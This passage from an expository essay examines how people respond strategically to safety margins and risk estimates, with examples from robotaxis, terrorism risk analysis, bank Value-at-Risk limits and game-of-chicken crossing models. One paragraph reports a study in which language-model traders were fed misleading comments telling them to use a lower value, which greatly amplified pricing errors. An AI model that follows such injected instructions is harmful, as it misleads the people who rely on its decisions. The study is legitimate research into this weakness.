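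To prevent large swings, they set each new margin to a weighted average of the old margin and the newly measured one. With a weight of 0.9 on the new measurement, an old margin of 2 metres and a measured margin of 1 metre give a new margin of 1.1 metres. When the margin shrinks, this is the same kind of average that Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use, except that the designer picks the weight instead of deriving it from κ. But when the margin has to grow, averaging leaves it too small. If the old margin is 2 metres and the measured margin is 2.5 metres, the new margin is 2.45 metres, which is less than the car needed even before people respond to the change.

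Binny and Dixit therefore guarantee safety only at the fixed point, and earlier rounds can be dangerous. The table shows what happened when one vehicle recalibrated and the other used no margin. The region was allowed to miss 15% of the time.

| Round | Runs with a collision | Misses | Reached the goal without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no margin) | 42.5% | – | 57.5% |
| 1 | 0% | 0.2% | 92.0% |
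| 2 | 6.5% | 16.6% | 90.5% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 12.25% | 93.5% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 12.35% | 96.5% |

The margin was too wide in round 1, and the correction in round 2 made it too narrow. Such rounds are harmless in a simulator, but on a public road they would put people nearby at risk.

With the single calibration, which used the same total amount of data, there were no collisions, but only 90.5% of runs succeeded. Recalibration mainly improved progress. There was one collision in 200 runs with recalibration, and there were three when the researchers also retrained the predictor each round. These numbers are too small to show whether recalibration made collisions more likely.

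Binny and Dixit reported their largest improvement with three vehicles that all used margins. Recalibrating and retraining the predictor raised the share of successful runs to 97.0%, from 88.5% with a single calibration. Recalibration alone reduced misses from 40.4% to 11.0%, just above the 10% target, but left the success rate at 87.5%.

They had stopped after four rounds, when the margins were no longer changing much. When they continued recalibrating without retraining, the margins began to swing again, so they concluded that the fixed point was unstable. A small change between two rounds is therefore weak evidence that the system has settled.

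### When responses jump

The proofs assume that small changes in the car's policy have small effects on behaviour, but many decisions on the road change abruptly. A pedestrian who would cross in front of a car travelling at 19 km/h might wait for one travelling at 20, and within a few seconds the two possible paths are metres apart. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues need a limit on how far each person's path can move when the policy changes, and one such decision can make that limit enormous.

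The other two proofs only need the distribution of behaviour to change smoothly. This can hold even if everyone makes sudden decisions, as long as they switch at different points. Mahrous and Di Pietro illustrate this with a bank that moves its cut-off for loans slightly. Applicants gain or lose a loan abruptly, but only if their scores lie between the old cut-off and the new one. The response is stronger when more applicants have scores near the cut-off. Similarly, if drivers differ in how cautious a car must be before they take advantage of it, making the car slightly more cautious affects only a few drivers. If they all learned the same trick from a video, most might switch at once.

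An invented example shows how a shared switch affects the update rule. Suppose pedestrians keep to their predicted paths when a car leaves them at least 1.5 metres, so the needed margin is 1 metre. If the car leaves less, they swerve widely, and the needed margin jumps to 1.8 metres. The car's makers have measured behaviour only at wide margins, where it hardly varies, so they think a κ of 0.2 is generous.

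The makers start with a margin of 2 metres, measure a need of 1 metre, and reduce the margin to 1.17. People start swerving, so 1.17 metres is far too little. The makers measure a need of 1.8 metres and raise the margin to 1.96. People stop swerving, the measured need falls back to 1 metre, and the makers follow the rule and cut the margin to 1.16. The margin will keep alternating between about 1.16 and 1.96 metres, with too little coverage in every other round. No fixed point exists, because any margin below 1.5 metres leads to a need of 1.8 metres, while any margin above 1.5 leads to a need of only 1 metre.

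Strategic agents are especially likely to change their behavior in jumps. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) notes that performative prediction assumes people adapt smoothly, while other models start from what people want. If a loan requires a score of 600, an applicant with a score of 590 has good reason to raise it, while one with a score of 400 may have none.

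Mahrous and Di Pietro work through an example with strategic agents, whose responses are smooth because their benefit increases steadily with their score instead of jumping at the cut-off. L grows as it becomes easier for people to change their score. By the same reasoning, L could be large on a road, where pulling in ahead of a car that always brakes takes a driver almost no effort.

### When people learn, wait or behave well for a while

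The methods also assume that people's behaviour depends only on the policy the car is using now. Most of the simulations made this true by design. The simulated pedestrian followed a fixed formula, the other drones flew by policies they had learned beforehand, and in Binny and Dixit's two-vehicle runs the other vehicle used no margin in any round. In the three-vehicle runs, all three vehicles recalibrated their margins, so the others did adapt between rounds. Real people can also change between rounds by learning. In the walk-in simulator experiment with the misleading light, people responded differently the second time they met the same failure.

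Suppose pedestrians take a year to learn that a car always brakes, and the share who step out at a short gap rises steadily from 2% to 20%. In the crossing example, the car exceeds its limit once that share passes 5%, which would happen about two months after the car went on sale. Recalibrating in the first month would leave the policy unchanged, because the measured share would be about 3%.

Both methods stop when the margin settles, so they would miss any learning that continues afterwards. The makers could keep measuring, or they could adjust the region after every error, as other methods do to provide a guarantee about the long-run average. *Performative Risk Control* (2025), which extends risk control to predictions that influence people, mentions work from 2022 in which behaviour depends on the whole history of deployed models. Modelling behaviour this way can account for slow learning,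 but the makers must then find out how long people take to adjust.

A strategic agent can also deliberately delay changing its behavior. A driver who plans to cut in front of robotaxis could wait while the makers are collecting data and start once they have settled on a margin. The makers' records would be accurate, but only for the period when the driver was waiting.

Strategic agents can also influence the margin. Of 1,000 recorded errors, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues take the 939th smallest, which leaves 61 above it. People who control 62 of the encounters can therefore push the margin as high as they like by moving erratically, until the car is too cautious to make progress. To shrink the margin, the people responsible for the largest errors would have to move predictably while the makers are measuring, and could return to their old habits afterward. Another round of measurement would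 detect the change, unless they knew when it was taking place and moved predictably again.

Hardly anyone on a busy street takes part in enough encounters to do this alone, but at a freight depot gate, a dozen regular drivers might supply most of the data.

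## Risk estimates that adversaries and markets act on

Years before self-driving taxis went into commercial service, terrorism analysts and bank regulators had to deal with people who respond to risk estimates. Both groups borrowed methods that engineers had developed for machines and natural hazards, and critics objected that terrorists and traders don't behave like machines or the weather.

### The dispute over terrorism risk

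After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government merged 22 agencies into the Department of Homeland Security, and Congress urged it to work with the national laboratories on assessing terrorism risk. The laboratories proposed probabilistic risk assessment, a method first used for nuclear reactor accidents. Applied to terrorism, it multiplies three estimates:

risk = P(attack) × P(success, given an attack) × consequences.

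The crossing calculation likewise multiplies the chance that someone steps out by the chance that the car then fails to stop.

*Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, 2010) makes the case for using the method. It argues that estimating the probability of an attack is not fundamentally different from estimating the probability that a pump will fail, because every probability depends on what the assessor knows at the time. This doesn't require terrorists to act at random. An attacker may have chosen a target months ago, but an analyst who doesn't know which one can still assign a 30% probability to the harbour being the target.

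Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, reply that attackers may use the estimate to choose an attack. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender has probably prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they seem unlikely to work. The attacker picks the third, so the ranking turns out wrong because the attacker knew it.

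A ranking can also be self-fulfilling. If attackers have no idea which plan would work, they may try the one the defender's experts consider most likely to succeed. Any ranking, even a random one, would then predict the attack correctly. The experts could produce the same list in both cases, so the defender can't tell from the list alone which attack to expect.

### Two targets and a better-informed attacker

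Keeping the assessment secret would prevent both of these problems, but Brown and Cox give another example, in which secrecy doesn't help. An attacker can choose plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded against an undefended target. The defender can spend the whole budget on one target, which cuts the deaths from a successful attack there to 100,000, or split it between the two, which cuts them to 200,000 at either. The attacker wants only to succeed, so the defence doesn't affect the choice of plan.

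With no further information, the attacker picks B. The defender should then spend everything on B, which saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average, compared with 480,000 for splitting.

Now suppose the attacker can research B beforehand and find out for certain whether it will work. There is a 60% chance that the answer is yes, in which case the attacker goes ahead with B. Otherwise the attacker tries A, which still has a 30% chance of success. Defending only B saves

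0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives,

while splitting the defence saves

0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000 lives.

| Defence | Lives saved if the attacker does no research | Lives saved if the attacker researches B |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on B | 540,000 | 540,000 |
| Split | 480,000 | 576,000 |
| Everything on A | 0 | 108,000 |

The defender's 60% may be perfectly calibrated, meaning that 60% of plans like B would work. But it is the chance of success before anyone has researched the plan, and the attacker decides after researching it. The attacker tries B only when it will work, so all attacks on B succeed, not just 60% of them. The other 40% of the time, the attacker targets A, where the defender expected no attack.

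Ezell and colleagues could fairly answer that a defender who knows about the research can work this out in advance. The 60% and 40% chances of facing B and A follow from the defender's own knowledge, and they lead to the right decision. So the example shows that it is a mistake to leave out what the attacker may learn, not that it is a mistake to condition on present knowledge. Brown and Cox accept that defenders can model what the attacker may learn with decision trees or game trees.

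The problem is harder when the defender doesn't know what the attacker can find out. The chance of an attack on A is zero if the attacker can research nothing, 40% if the attacker can research B, and 30% if the attacker can research both plans and prefers A when both would work. Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence whose largest expected loss across such possibilities is smallest. Here that means splitting the money, which limits expected deaths to 144,000, compared with 342,000 if everything goes to B.

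They also suggest that better information for attackers can reduce the threat, because an attacker who researches both plans gives up 28% of the time. This research does reduce attempts, but it doesn't reduce deaths, because every remaining attack succeeds. The chance of a successful attack is 72%, the same as when the attacker researches only B and higher than the 60% without research.

### What the defender's records leave out

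Ezell and Andrew Collins replied in a letter that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't show that other methods would work at full scale. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox answered that analysts can't consider knowledge they don't have, and that one small counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. They are right about the counterexample, but it provides little evidence of how often the method fails in practice.

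One of their counterexamples uses invented attack records. Elite attackers carried out some of the attacks and ordinary attackers carried out the rest, but the defender sees only the combined totals.

| | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Total, as the defender sees it | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

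B is the easier attack for both groups. To the defender, A looks about four times as likely to succeed, but only because elite attackers usually chose it. If the defender strengthens A and everyone switches to B, the overall success rate rises from 29% to 49%, assuming each group's success rate with B stays the same. The 91% comes from only 11 attacks, so an attacker might not trust it either, but the reversal doesn't depend on its exact value.

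The defender's records are a poor guide to which attacks people will choose under a new defence, because they describe who chose which attack under the old one. This is the problem of a policy-dependent distribution. It arises even though the records are accurate and the defender has counted correctly, and collecting more records under the old policy doesn't solve it.

Brown and Cox also cite a 2010 evaluation of a US military system for forecasting political crises. The system's targets were 80% accuracy and 70% precision. Simple models that relied heavily on events in the previous period came close to both targets, but such models are bound to miss every new conflict and every end to an old one.

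### Spreading a defence or concentrating it

*Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) works out how to divide a limited budget among several sites when each unit of money reduces the damage by a fixed amount. The best policy against chance is to concentrate the money where it most reduces expected damage, while the best policy against a strategic opponent is to spread it so that the most vulnerable site becomes a less attractive target. Neither policy funds sites in proportion to their risk, which is the common practice.

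Suppose a strike would do 100 units of damage at one site and 80 at another. A defender has five guards, each of whom reduces the damage by 10 at the first site or by 5 at the second. If lightning is equally likely to hit either site, all five guards should go to the first, leaving damages of 50 and 80, or 65 on average. An opponent would then strike the second site and do 80. With three guards at the first site and two at the second, both damages are 70, so the opponent gains nothing by choosing between them, but the average damage from lightning rises from 65 to 70.

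Some chance-constrained planners concentrate risk in a similar way. Marques Barbosa and Löfberg's planner accepts more risk where the path is tight, which is efficient when the only disturbance is random noise. But someone who wanted to cause a collision and could choose when to act would have good reason to act on that stretch.

### Value-at-Risk as a chance constraint

Banks limit their trading losses with a measure called Value-at-Risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed with only a chosen probability over a chosen period. With a probability of 1% and a period of one day, a limit on Value-at-Risk is the chance constraint

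P(loss in one day > limit) ≤ 0.01.

If price changes are Gaussian, the bank can use the same multiplier as a car's planner, which is 2.33 standard deviations at the 1% risk level. Suppose the limit is $2.33 million and the bank's shares move with a standard deviation of 1% a day, so the bank may hold $100 million of them. If the market becomes turbulent and the measured standard deviation doubles to 2%, the bank may hold only $50 million and has to sell half.

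A single small bank can sell shares to stay within its risk limit without affecting the price. But banks often have similar investments and similar models, so they may all have to sell the same shares on the same day. The price then falls further, measured risk rises again, and the banks have to sell more. Their combined sales make the losses larger, even though each bank's limit is meant to keep it safe.

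In *Endogenous Risk*, Danielsson and Shin (2002) define endogenous risk as risk from shocks that arise or grow inside a system rather than arrive from outside. This risk appears when people react to their surroundings and their reactions change those surroundings. The paper compares ordinary risk models to roulette, where bets don't affect the wheel, and says that markets are more like poker.

Their first example is London's Millennium Bridge, which swayed so violently when it opened in June 2000 that some people clung to the rails. It then closed for more than 18 months. Each walker pushes slightly to the left and right, about once a second. If everyone's steps were independent, the pushes would mostly cancel, and the probability of a thousand people walking in step would be almost zero. But when the deck moved, everyone adjusted their balance at the same time, which pushed it further. In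 later tests, the sway grew only slightly until there were 156 people on the bridge, then increased sharply when ten more joined them. Igor Belykh and colleagues argued in 2021 that people can start such a sway without walking in step, but they also attributed it to how walkers keep their balance. The people on the bridge were reactive agents who did not intend to shake it.

The same loop occurred in the stock market crash of October 1987. Funds worth around $100 billion, about 3% of the market, followed formal rules for selling as prices fell. From Wednesday 14 to Friday 16 October, the market dropped about 10%. Under these rules, the funds should have sold $12 billion, but they had sold only $4 billion by the weekend, and the remaining sales helped to overwhelm the market on Monday. Danielsson and Shin think the 3% figure understates the selling, because many other investors used informal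 versions of the same rule.

Ordinary risk models treat price changes as chance events that traders' actions don't affect. This is adequate when traders hold different positions and opinions, and it does little harm in calm markets, but banks need their risk limits mainly for crises. In *Asset Price Dynamics with Value-at-Risk Constrained Traders*, Zigrand, Danielsson and Shin simulated a market with and without such limits. With the limits, prices were lower and slumps were deeper and longer.

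Regulators have sometimes broken the loop by relaxing the constraint. British life insurers normally had to show they could survive a further 25% fall in the market. After the September 2001 attacks, the authorities suspended this test for several weeks so that insurers wouldn't have to sell shares into a falling market. The suspension left each insurer less protected at a dangerous time but lowered the risk to all of them.

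### Trading against a known seller

A firm that must sell when its losses reach a limit has in effect committed to a policy. *Predatory Trading* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2005) shows how other traders who know about the policy can profit from it.

In their numerical example, two funds each own 8 shares priced at 116, and the price moves by one point for every share the funds buy or sell. One fund is in distress and must sell everything. If the other fund waited, the sale would push the price down to 108, and the seller would receive an average of 112 per share, or 896 in all. The other fund would then buy 2 shares, reaching its limit of 10 and raising the price to 110.

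But the other fund does better by selling its 8 shares at the same time. The price then falls to 100, and the distressed fund receives an average of 108 per share, or 864 in total. The other fund then buys 10 shares as the price climbs back to 110. It ends up with the same 10 shares as if it had waited, plus an extra 32 in cash, which equals the distressed fund's loss.

The predator can also cause the distress. Its selling pushes the price down, which may make a fund that was still within its limit breach it.

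Competition among predators reduces the overshoot, because they all want to buy back cheaply and so start buying before the forced sale is over. Brunnermeier and Pedersen's formulas give an overshoot of 10 points in the example above, about 3.3 points in a related example with two predators and one seller, and about 0.3 points with 18 predators, nine sellers and the same total holdings. If other traders have enough spare money to buy, nobody gains by selling first.

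The real cases cited are mostly anecdotal. In the best-known one, the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed in 1998 while other firms allegedly sold the assets they knew it had to sell. Large funds limit what they disclose about their positions because of this danger. A car maker can't hide how its cars brake, because anyone at the kerb can watch them.

### AI traders

Danielsson returned to the subject with Andreas Uthemann in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (2024). In their game-theoretic model, AI makes crises faster and more severe, partly because AI systems are quick and rely on the same data. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) considers ordinary investors whose AI advisers all run on one underlying model. These investors might sell together even without similar holdings or a common risk limit.

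Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, simulated a market with a single asset whose true value jumped twice during 100 rounds. They mixed AI traders, run by a language model, with traders who bought and sold at random. When the information was accurate, the price followed the true value more closely as the share of AI traders rose. Then, in each round, the researchers showed every AI trader comments claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. In markets with only AI traders, the pricing error rose to five to seven times the error in markets with only random traders.

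The comments also told the traders to use the lower value, and each condition had only three runs. The experiment therefore shows how much damage a shared mistake can do but doesn't measure how often one would occur.

In a separate test, Ross and colleagues gave seven models the same 64 trading decisions and looked at the part of each answer that the gap between price and value didn't explain. If ρ is the average correlation between the models in this part, and σ² is its variance for one model, the variance of the average over N models is

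(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

Only the first term shrinks as N grows. The second term was about half of σ² in the data, so even an unlimited number of such models would remove only about half the variance. More capable models resembled one another more, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. These findings rest on 21 pairs drawn from only seven models, so the pairs are not independent evidence.

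AI traders also respond to one another. *Machine Spirits* (2026) reports that leading models switched from trading on an asset's underlying value to following price trends when the traders around them did so. A risk model calibrated on one such trader in a market without trend-followers would therefore mispredict how it trades in a market with them.

### What carries over to the road

The crossing example has the same problem as the attack records. The car's makers measured a 2% failure rate among people who now step out at a short gap, and those people may mostly be quick walkers who clear the lane in time. If a more cautious car leads slower people to try it too, the car could hit a larger share of the people who step out, even with the same brakes.

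The comparison is much weaker for motives. A terrorist and a pedestrian in a hurry may both study a policy before acting, but the terrorist wants to cause harm and the pedestrian wants to avoid it. Suppose the 2% of short gaps at which the car fails to stop are exactly those with ice that people at the kerb can see. A pedestrian who wants to save time steps out only when there is no ice, so the car always stops and the makers' 2% estimate is too high. Someone staging a crash for insurance money waits for ice, so the car never stops and the estimate is far too low.

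For ordinary road users, much of the danger comes from misjudgement. Pedestrians who overlook ice or trust a car's brakes too much can be hit even if they never wanted to test the car.

A crash can also discourage the behaviour that caused it, much as the misleading light made people in the walk-in simulator more careful. A falling price, by contrast, forces more sales. But until something goes wrong, a good record can make people bolder. Danielsson and Shin describe this happening before the 1998 crisis, when calm markets encouraged funds to borrow more and crowd into the same trades.

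A driver who cuts in front of a robotaxi gains a few seconds and delays the robotaxi by a few. Neither gains from a crash, so the first harm from such behaviour is likely to be delay. Competition among predatory traders protects a distressed fund because they bid against each other to buy back their shares. Drivers who cut in have nothing to buy back, so having more of them only adds to the robotaxi's delay.

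## Why a policy of always yielding invites exploitation

People who know that a car will stop for anyone in its way can always go first. Game theorists model contests over who gives way as a game of chicken, in which each player wants the other to yield but a collision is the worst outcome for both.

### The game of chicken

Two drivers speed towards each other on a narrow road. Whoever swerves loses face, but if neither swerves, both may die. The glossary entry *Game of Chicken* gives these payoffs, with Driver 1's first in each cell:

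| | Driver 2 stays on course | Driver 2 swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1 stays on course** | −100, −100 | 1, −1 |
| **Driver 1 swerves** | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Driver 1 does best by swerving if Driver 2 stays on course, which loses 1 instead of 100, and by staying on course if Driver 2 swerves. The game therefore has two equilibria in which one driver stays on course and the other swerves, and each driver prefers the one where the other swerves.

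In another equilibrium, both drivers choose at random and stay on course 1% of the time. Against such an opponent, staying on course earns 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 on average. Swerving also earns −0.01, so neither driver gains by changing the odds. They crash in one game out of 10,000. Both would do slightly better if they always swerved, but then each would have a reason to stay on course.

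### Crossing in front of a car that always stops

*Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) treats a crosswalk as a game of chicken between a pedestrian and a driver. Drivers don't normally want to hit anyone, but a few are drunk or distracted, and pedestrians have far more to lose from a collision. On most streets, pedestrians therefore wait even when they have the right of way. Local habits reinforce this because stepping out is riskier where pedestrians normally wait, as Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* explains.

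Millard-Ball then replaces the driver with a self-driving car that avoids risk, obeys the law and never gets drunk or distracted. The pedestrian knows this and can cross with impunity, as long as the car has enough room to brake.

That condition leaves some threat in place, because even a car that always tries to yield can't stop instantly. On a dry road, a car that reacts in half a second needs about 14.5 metres to stop from 40 km/h, but only about 5 metres from 20 km/h. A car that slows whenever it sees people at the kerb therefore gives them more chances to step out safely.

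Millard-Ball thinks this could be good for cities. People could cross wherever they liked, children could play on residential streets, and cyclists could ride in traffic without cars forcing them aside. Cars would lose much of their speed advantage in dense centres, so more people might walk or cycle. Passengers would fare worse. In UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*, he compares the ride to a trip through a street full of unsupervised five-year-olds.

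City governments might instead put up fences and fine people for crossing in the wrong place, or travellers might keep driving themselves because it is faster. Millard-Ball also expects self-driving cars to cut in front of one another, since each can count on the other to brake. He calls the analysis a thought experiment, and it contains no observations of how people behave around such cars.

### How safe a car must be before stepping out pays

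Suppose that crossing first is worth 1 to a pedestrian, waiting is worth 0 and being hit is worth −1,000. If the car fails to yield with probability p, stepping out is worth

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−1,000) = 1 − 1,001p

on average. This is positive when p is below 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. If the makers convince everyone that their car hits only 0.05% of the people who step out, stepping out is worth about 0.5, and a self-interested pedestrian does it every time. A credible guarantee at this level therefore creates the incentive to step out. A pedestrian who doubts the guarantee and puts the risk at 0.5% still waits.

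In the earlier crossing example, the certified risk of 0.04% was an average over all encounters, including the 98% in which nobody stepped out at a short gap. The car hit 2% of the pedestrians who did, so stepping out was worth about −19 to them. Pedestrians who mistook the certified 0.04% for their own risk would value stepping out at +0.6.

If the car hits at most 0.05% of the people who step out, however many do, it stays within the makers' limit of 0.1% per encounter even when everyone steps out. But in 100,000 encounters it could then hit as many as 50 people, compared with about one if only 2% stepped out. It would also have to brake in every encounter.

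In mixed traffic, pedestrians have less incentive to step out in front of self-driving cars if they can't tell which cars those are. Suppose 10% of the cars on a street have human drivers, who would hit 2% of the people who stepped out in front of them. These drivers alone make the risk of stepping out 0.2%, which is enough to keep pedestrians at the kerb even when the approaching car is self-driving.

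### Sequential chicken

In ordinary chicken, each player decides once, while a pedestrian and a car can adjust to each other as they approach. Fox, Camara and Markkula (2018), in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, model this with colleagues as a series of small games called sequential chicken. In its basic form, the car and the pedestrian are the same distance from the point where their paths cross, and they lose equally from delay and from a collision. The game goes as follows:

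1. The path of each player is a row of squares leading to the crossing point.
2. In each turn, both choose at the same moment whether to move one square (slow) or two (fast).
3. If one goes slow while the other goes fast, the faster one is now ahead and will pass first. Neither has any reason to slow down again.
4. If both make the same choice, they are still level but closer to the crossing point, and they choose again.
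5. If they reach the crossing point together, they collide.

The solution works backwards from the collision, as an invented, simplified example shows. Suppose yielding delays a player by 1 second, going first causes no delay, and a collision is as bad for each player as losing 1,000 seconds. In the last turn, the players collide if they make the same choice, even if both go slow, because they then arrive together. Each player therefore has about a 50% chance of avoiding a collision at best, and loses the equivalent of about 500 seconds on average in the last turn.

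In the turn before, matching choices lead to that coin toss, so each player loses 500 seconds instead of 1,000. In general, if each player loses W seconds when their choices match, each goes slow with probability (W − 1)/(2W − 1) and loses an average of W²/(2W − 1) seconds. That average is the value of W for the turn before.

| Turns left | Cost of a matching choice (seconds) | Chance that each goes slow | Average cost to each (seconds) |
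|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 50% | 500 |
| 2 | 500 | 50% | 250 |
| 5 | 63 | 50% | 32 |
| 8 | 8.3 | 47% | 4.4 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 37% | 1.6 |
| 12 | 1.15 | 11% | 1.02 |

Far from the crossing point, both players usually keep going. The closer they get, the more likely each is to yield, though the chance never quite reaches one half. Starting from 12 turns away, they collide about once in 1,900 encounters.

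Fox and colleagues conclude that when the players can signal only through their positions, each player's best policy includes some chance of a collision. In *Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles*, Camara, Romano and colleagues (2018) argue that a car that always yields will make no progress, so it needs a credible threat of collision. They add that two polite road users can be almost as dangerous as two pushy ones, because they get closer together while each tries to let the other go first.

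The simplified game supports threats less than this conclusion suggests. From 12 turns away, the car goes first about half the time, which saves it half a second on average compared with always yielding. But it occasionally collides with the pedestrian, and by its own values, that risk is as bad as losing slightly more than half a second. The car therefore does no better than if it always yielded, and the pedestrian does much worse.

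The collisions also come from treating the players as identical. Chicken has two equilibria in which neither player chooses at random. Neither equilibrium involves a crash, and a traffic light or priority rule can pick one of them. Whether the claim about progress holds depends on how busy the street is. A car that meets one pedestrian a minute and loses six seconds to each spends 10% of its time waiting. It comes to a standstill only where pedestrians arrive faster than they clear the road.

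### Testing the model on people

Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, programmed a small self-driving vehicle to play sequential chicken with 27 volunteers, who each crossed in front of it 20 times. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second. The volunteers had to put one foot on every floor tile, which slowed them similarly.

The researchers recorded 572 moments at which a volunteer and the vehicle were on course to arrive together. The chance that the volunteer had already yielded rose from about zero at four metres from the vehicle to nearly one close to it, much as the model predicts. The model's curve fitted the data best when a collision was assumed to be only as bad as losing three seconds.

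Nobody would accept being hit by a real car to save three seconds, but this vehicle was very slow, a passenger could cut its power at any moment, and the model counts an uncomfortably close approach as a collision. The passenger had to make three emergency stops. The volunteers involved said they had been deliberately testing the passenger and would have been less aggressive if nobody had been able to stop the vehicle.

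Estimates of how strongly people want to avoid a collision differ enormously between settings. Pairs of people who walked towards each other in a laboratory behaved as if a collision were as bad as a delay of about three seconds, while people in virtual reality behaved as if avoiding one were worth almost any delay. The 16 players in Camara and colleagues' board-game study cared more about saving time than about avoiding collisions.

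A car that relies on threats needs an estimate of how bad a collision would seem to the other road user. If crossing first saves that person one second and a collision feels like losing three, the car would have to carry out its threat more than a quarter of the time to deter them, but if a collision feels like losing 1,000 seconds, 0.1% of the time is enough.

### Replacing rare collisions with frequent discomfort

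Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, call it undesirable and unethical to program a car to hit people occasionally. They point out that the equations work equally well with a milder penalty if the car imposes it more often. They consider horns and jets of water, but prefer to have the car make pushy pedestrians uncomfortable by coming close to them.

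In the crossing example, suppose that the car can make a crossing so unpleasant that it is worth −2 to the pedestrian instead of 1. If it does this in a share f of cases, stepping out is worth

(1 − f) × 1 + f × (−2) = 1 − 3f,

so the penalty deters crossing once the car imposes it in more than a third of cases.

A frequent penalty is also easier to learn from. Someone who crosses twice a day would experience it within a few days. If a car failed to yield 0.2% of the time, the same person would encounter a failure about once every eight months, and that failure might kill them. Pedestrians can't tell a risk of 0.05% from one of 0.2% by experience, so such a small risk would deter them only through the car's reputation.

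To work out how close is uncomfortable, Camara and Fox start from the distances that people like to keep from one another. The anthropologist Edward Hall put the edge of personal space at 1.2 metres and the edge of social space at 3.6 metres. Camara and Fox relate these distances to who could prevent a collision:

- In the crash zone, the car is too close to stop and the pedestrian is too slow to get clear.
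- In the trust zone, the car can still stop but the pedestrian can't get clear, so the pedestrian has to rely on the car.
- In the escape zone, the pedestrian can get clear without the car's help.

For a car moving at walking speed, the outer edge of the trust zone comes within 4% of Hall's social distance. The zones grow with speed. For a car two metres wide travelling at 20 km/h, with the same reaction time and dry road as before, the crash zone is about 5 metres long. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second can get clear only if the car is at least 7.9 metres away, so the trust zone runs from 5 to 7.9 metres. A car at that speed can't drive straight into someone's personal space and still be able to stop, so the method suits delivery robots on pavements better than ordinary traffic.

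The discomfort may also fade. If people dislike a close approach because the car might not stop, a long record of stopping will reassure them. The same record that encourages people to step out in front of the car would then also make a close approach less effective at deterring them. If the approach came to be worth −0.5 instead of −2, for example, the car would have to use it in more than two thirds of cases.

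### Punishing exploitation in the next encounter

A car can also yield now and retaliate later. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, adapted leader-follower play for this purpose. In a Stackelberg punishment, the leader picks the policy that is best for itself among those that hold the follower's payoff to a chosen cap:

maximise V_leader subject to V_follower ≤ θ.

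Both payoffs are calculated assuming that the follower plays a best response, and θ is the cap. Without the cap, this is ordinary leader-follower play. The cap ensures that the punishment harms the follower, while maximising the leader's own payoff keeps the leader from wasting more time than necessary.

Cooper and colleagues tested this in an online game about a one-lane bridge. A participant drove one car and a program drove the other. The car that started closer to the bridge had the right of way. Participants earned 13 cents a round, minus one cent for every two seconds they took to get across.

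In the control group of 18 people, the program backed off the bridge whenever a participant drove onto it out of turn. In the experimental group of 37, it did the same, but then punished the participant in the next round by taking the bridge first and driving slowly enough to hold their reward to two cents, which meant blocking the way for 18 seconds. If the participant respected the right of way, the program went back to cooperating.

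About 15% of each group never took advantage of the program. All 16 control participants who took advantage of it once did so again. In the experimental group, 14 of the 31 who took advantage of it stopped after the first time. The other 17 continued, though most of them stopped after a few punishments. A difference this large between the groups would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0016).

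The program also honked when participants took advantage of it and throughout each punishment round, so the horn may explain part of the effect. In informal trials without the horn, people didn't understand why the other car was behaving that way. Nobody can get hurt in an online game, and each participant met the same car for 20 rounds, whereas a car on a street usually meets a different person each time. To punish the right person, the car would have to recognise individuals and remember what they did, which Camara and Fox note would raise problems under data protection law. Blocking a real bridge for 18 seconds would also delay the car's own passengers and everyone behind it.

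### Caution and predictability

A policy is cautious if it avoids risk, and predictable if others can tell in advance what it will do. In the game of chicken, a driver who visibly removes the steering wheel is predictable but not cautious, and the other driver has to swerve. Collins's *Strategic moves and commitment* sets two conditions for an effective commitment, that it be observable and irreversible. A car that always yields meets both conditions, but it is committed to the losing move.

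A threat not to yield is harder to make credible than an inability to yield. Once somebody is in the road, any sensible driver would rather brake than hit them, and pedestrians know it. Software could remove that choice, but then the car would not brake even for someone who was in the road by mistake.

*Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (2025) illustrates the danger with a father and daughter waiting to cross the road as a car approaches. In the equilibrium that is best for the car, it keeps its speed and they wait. If they cross anyway, however rarely, the car hits them at speed, and the payoffs are −50 for the car and −100 for the family.

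Randomising can make a commitment less deadly. Suppose 5% of pedestrians step out whatever the car's policy is, perhaps because they are children or haven't heard about it. Everyone else knows the policy and acts on the payoffs in the crossing example.

| The car's policy | Pedestrians who step out | People hit in 100,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Never yields | 5% | 5,000 |
| Fails to yield 0.2% of the time | 5% | 10 |
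| Tries to yield every time but fails 0.05% of the time | 100% | 50 |

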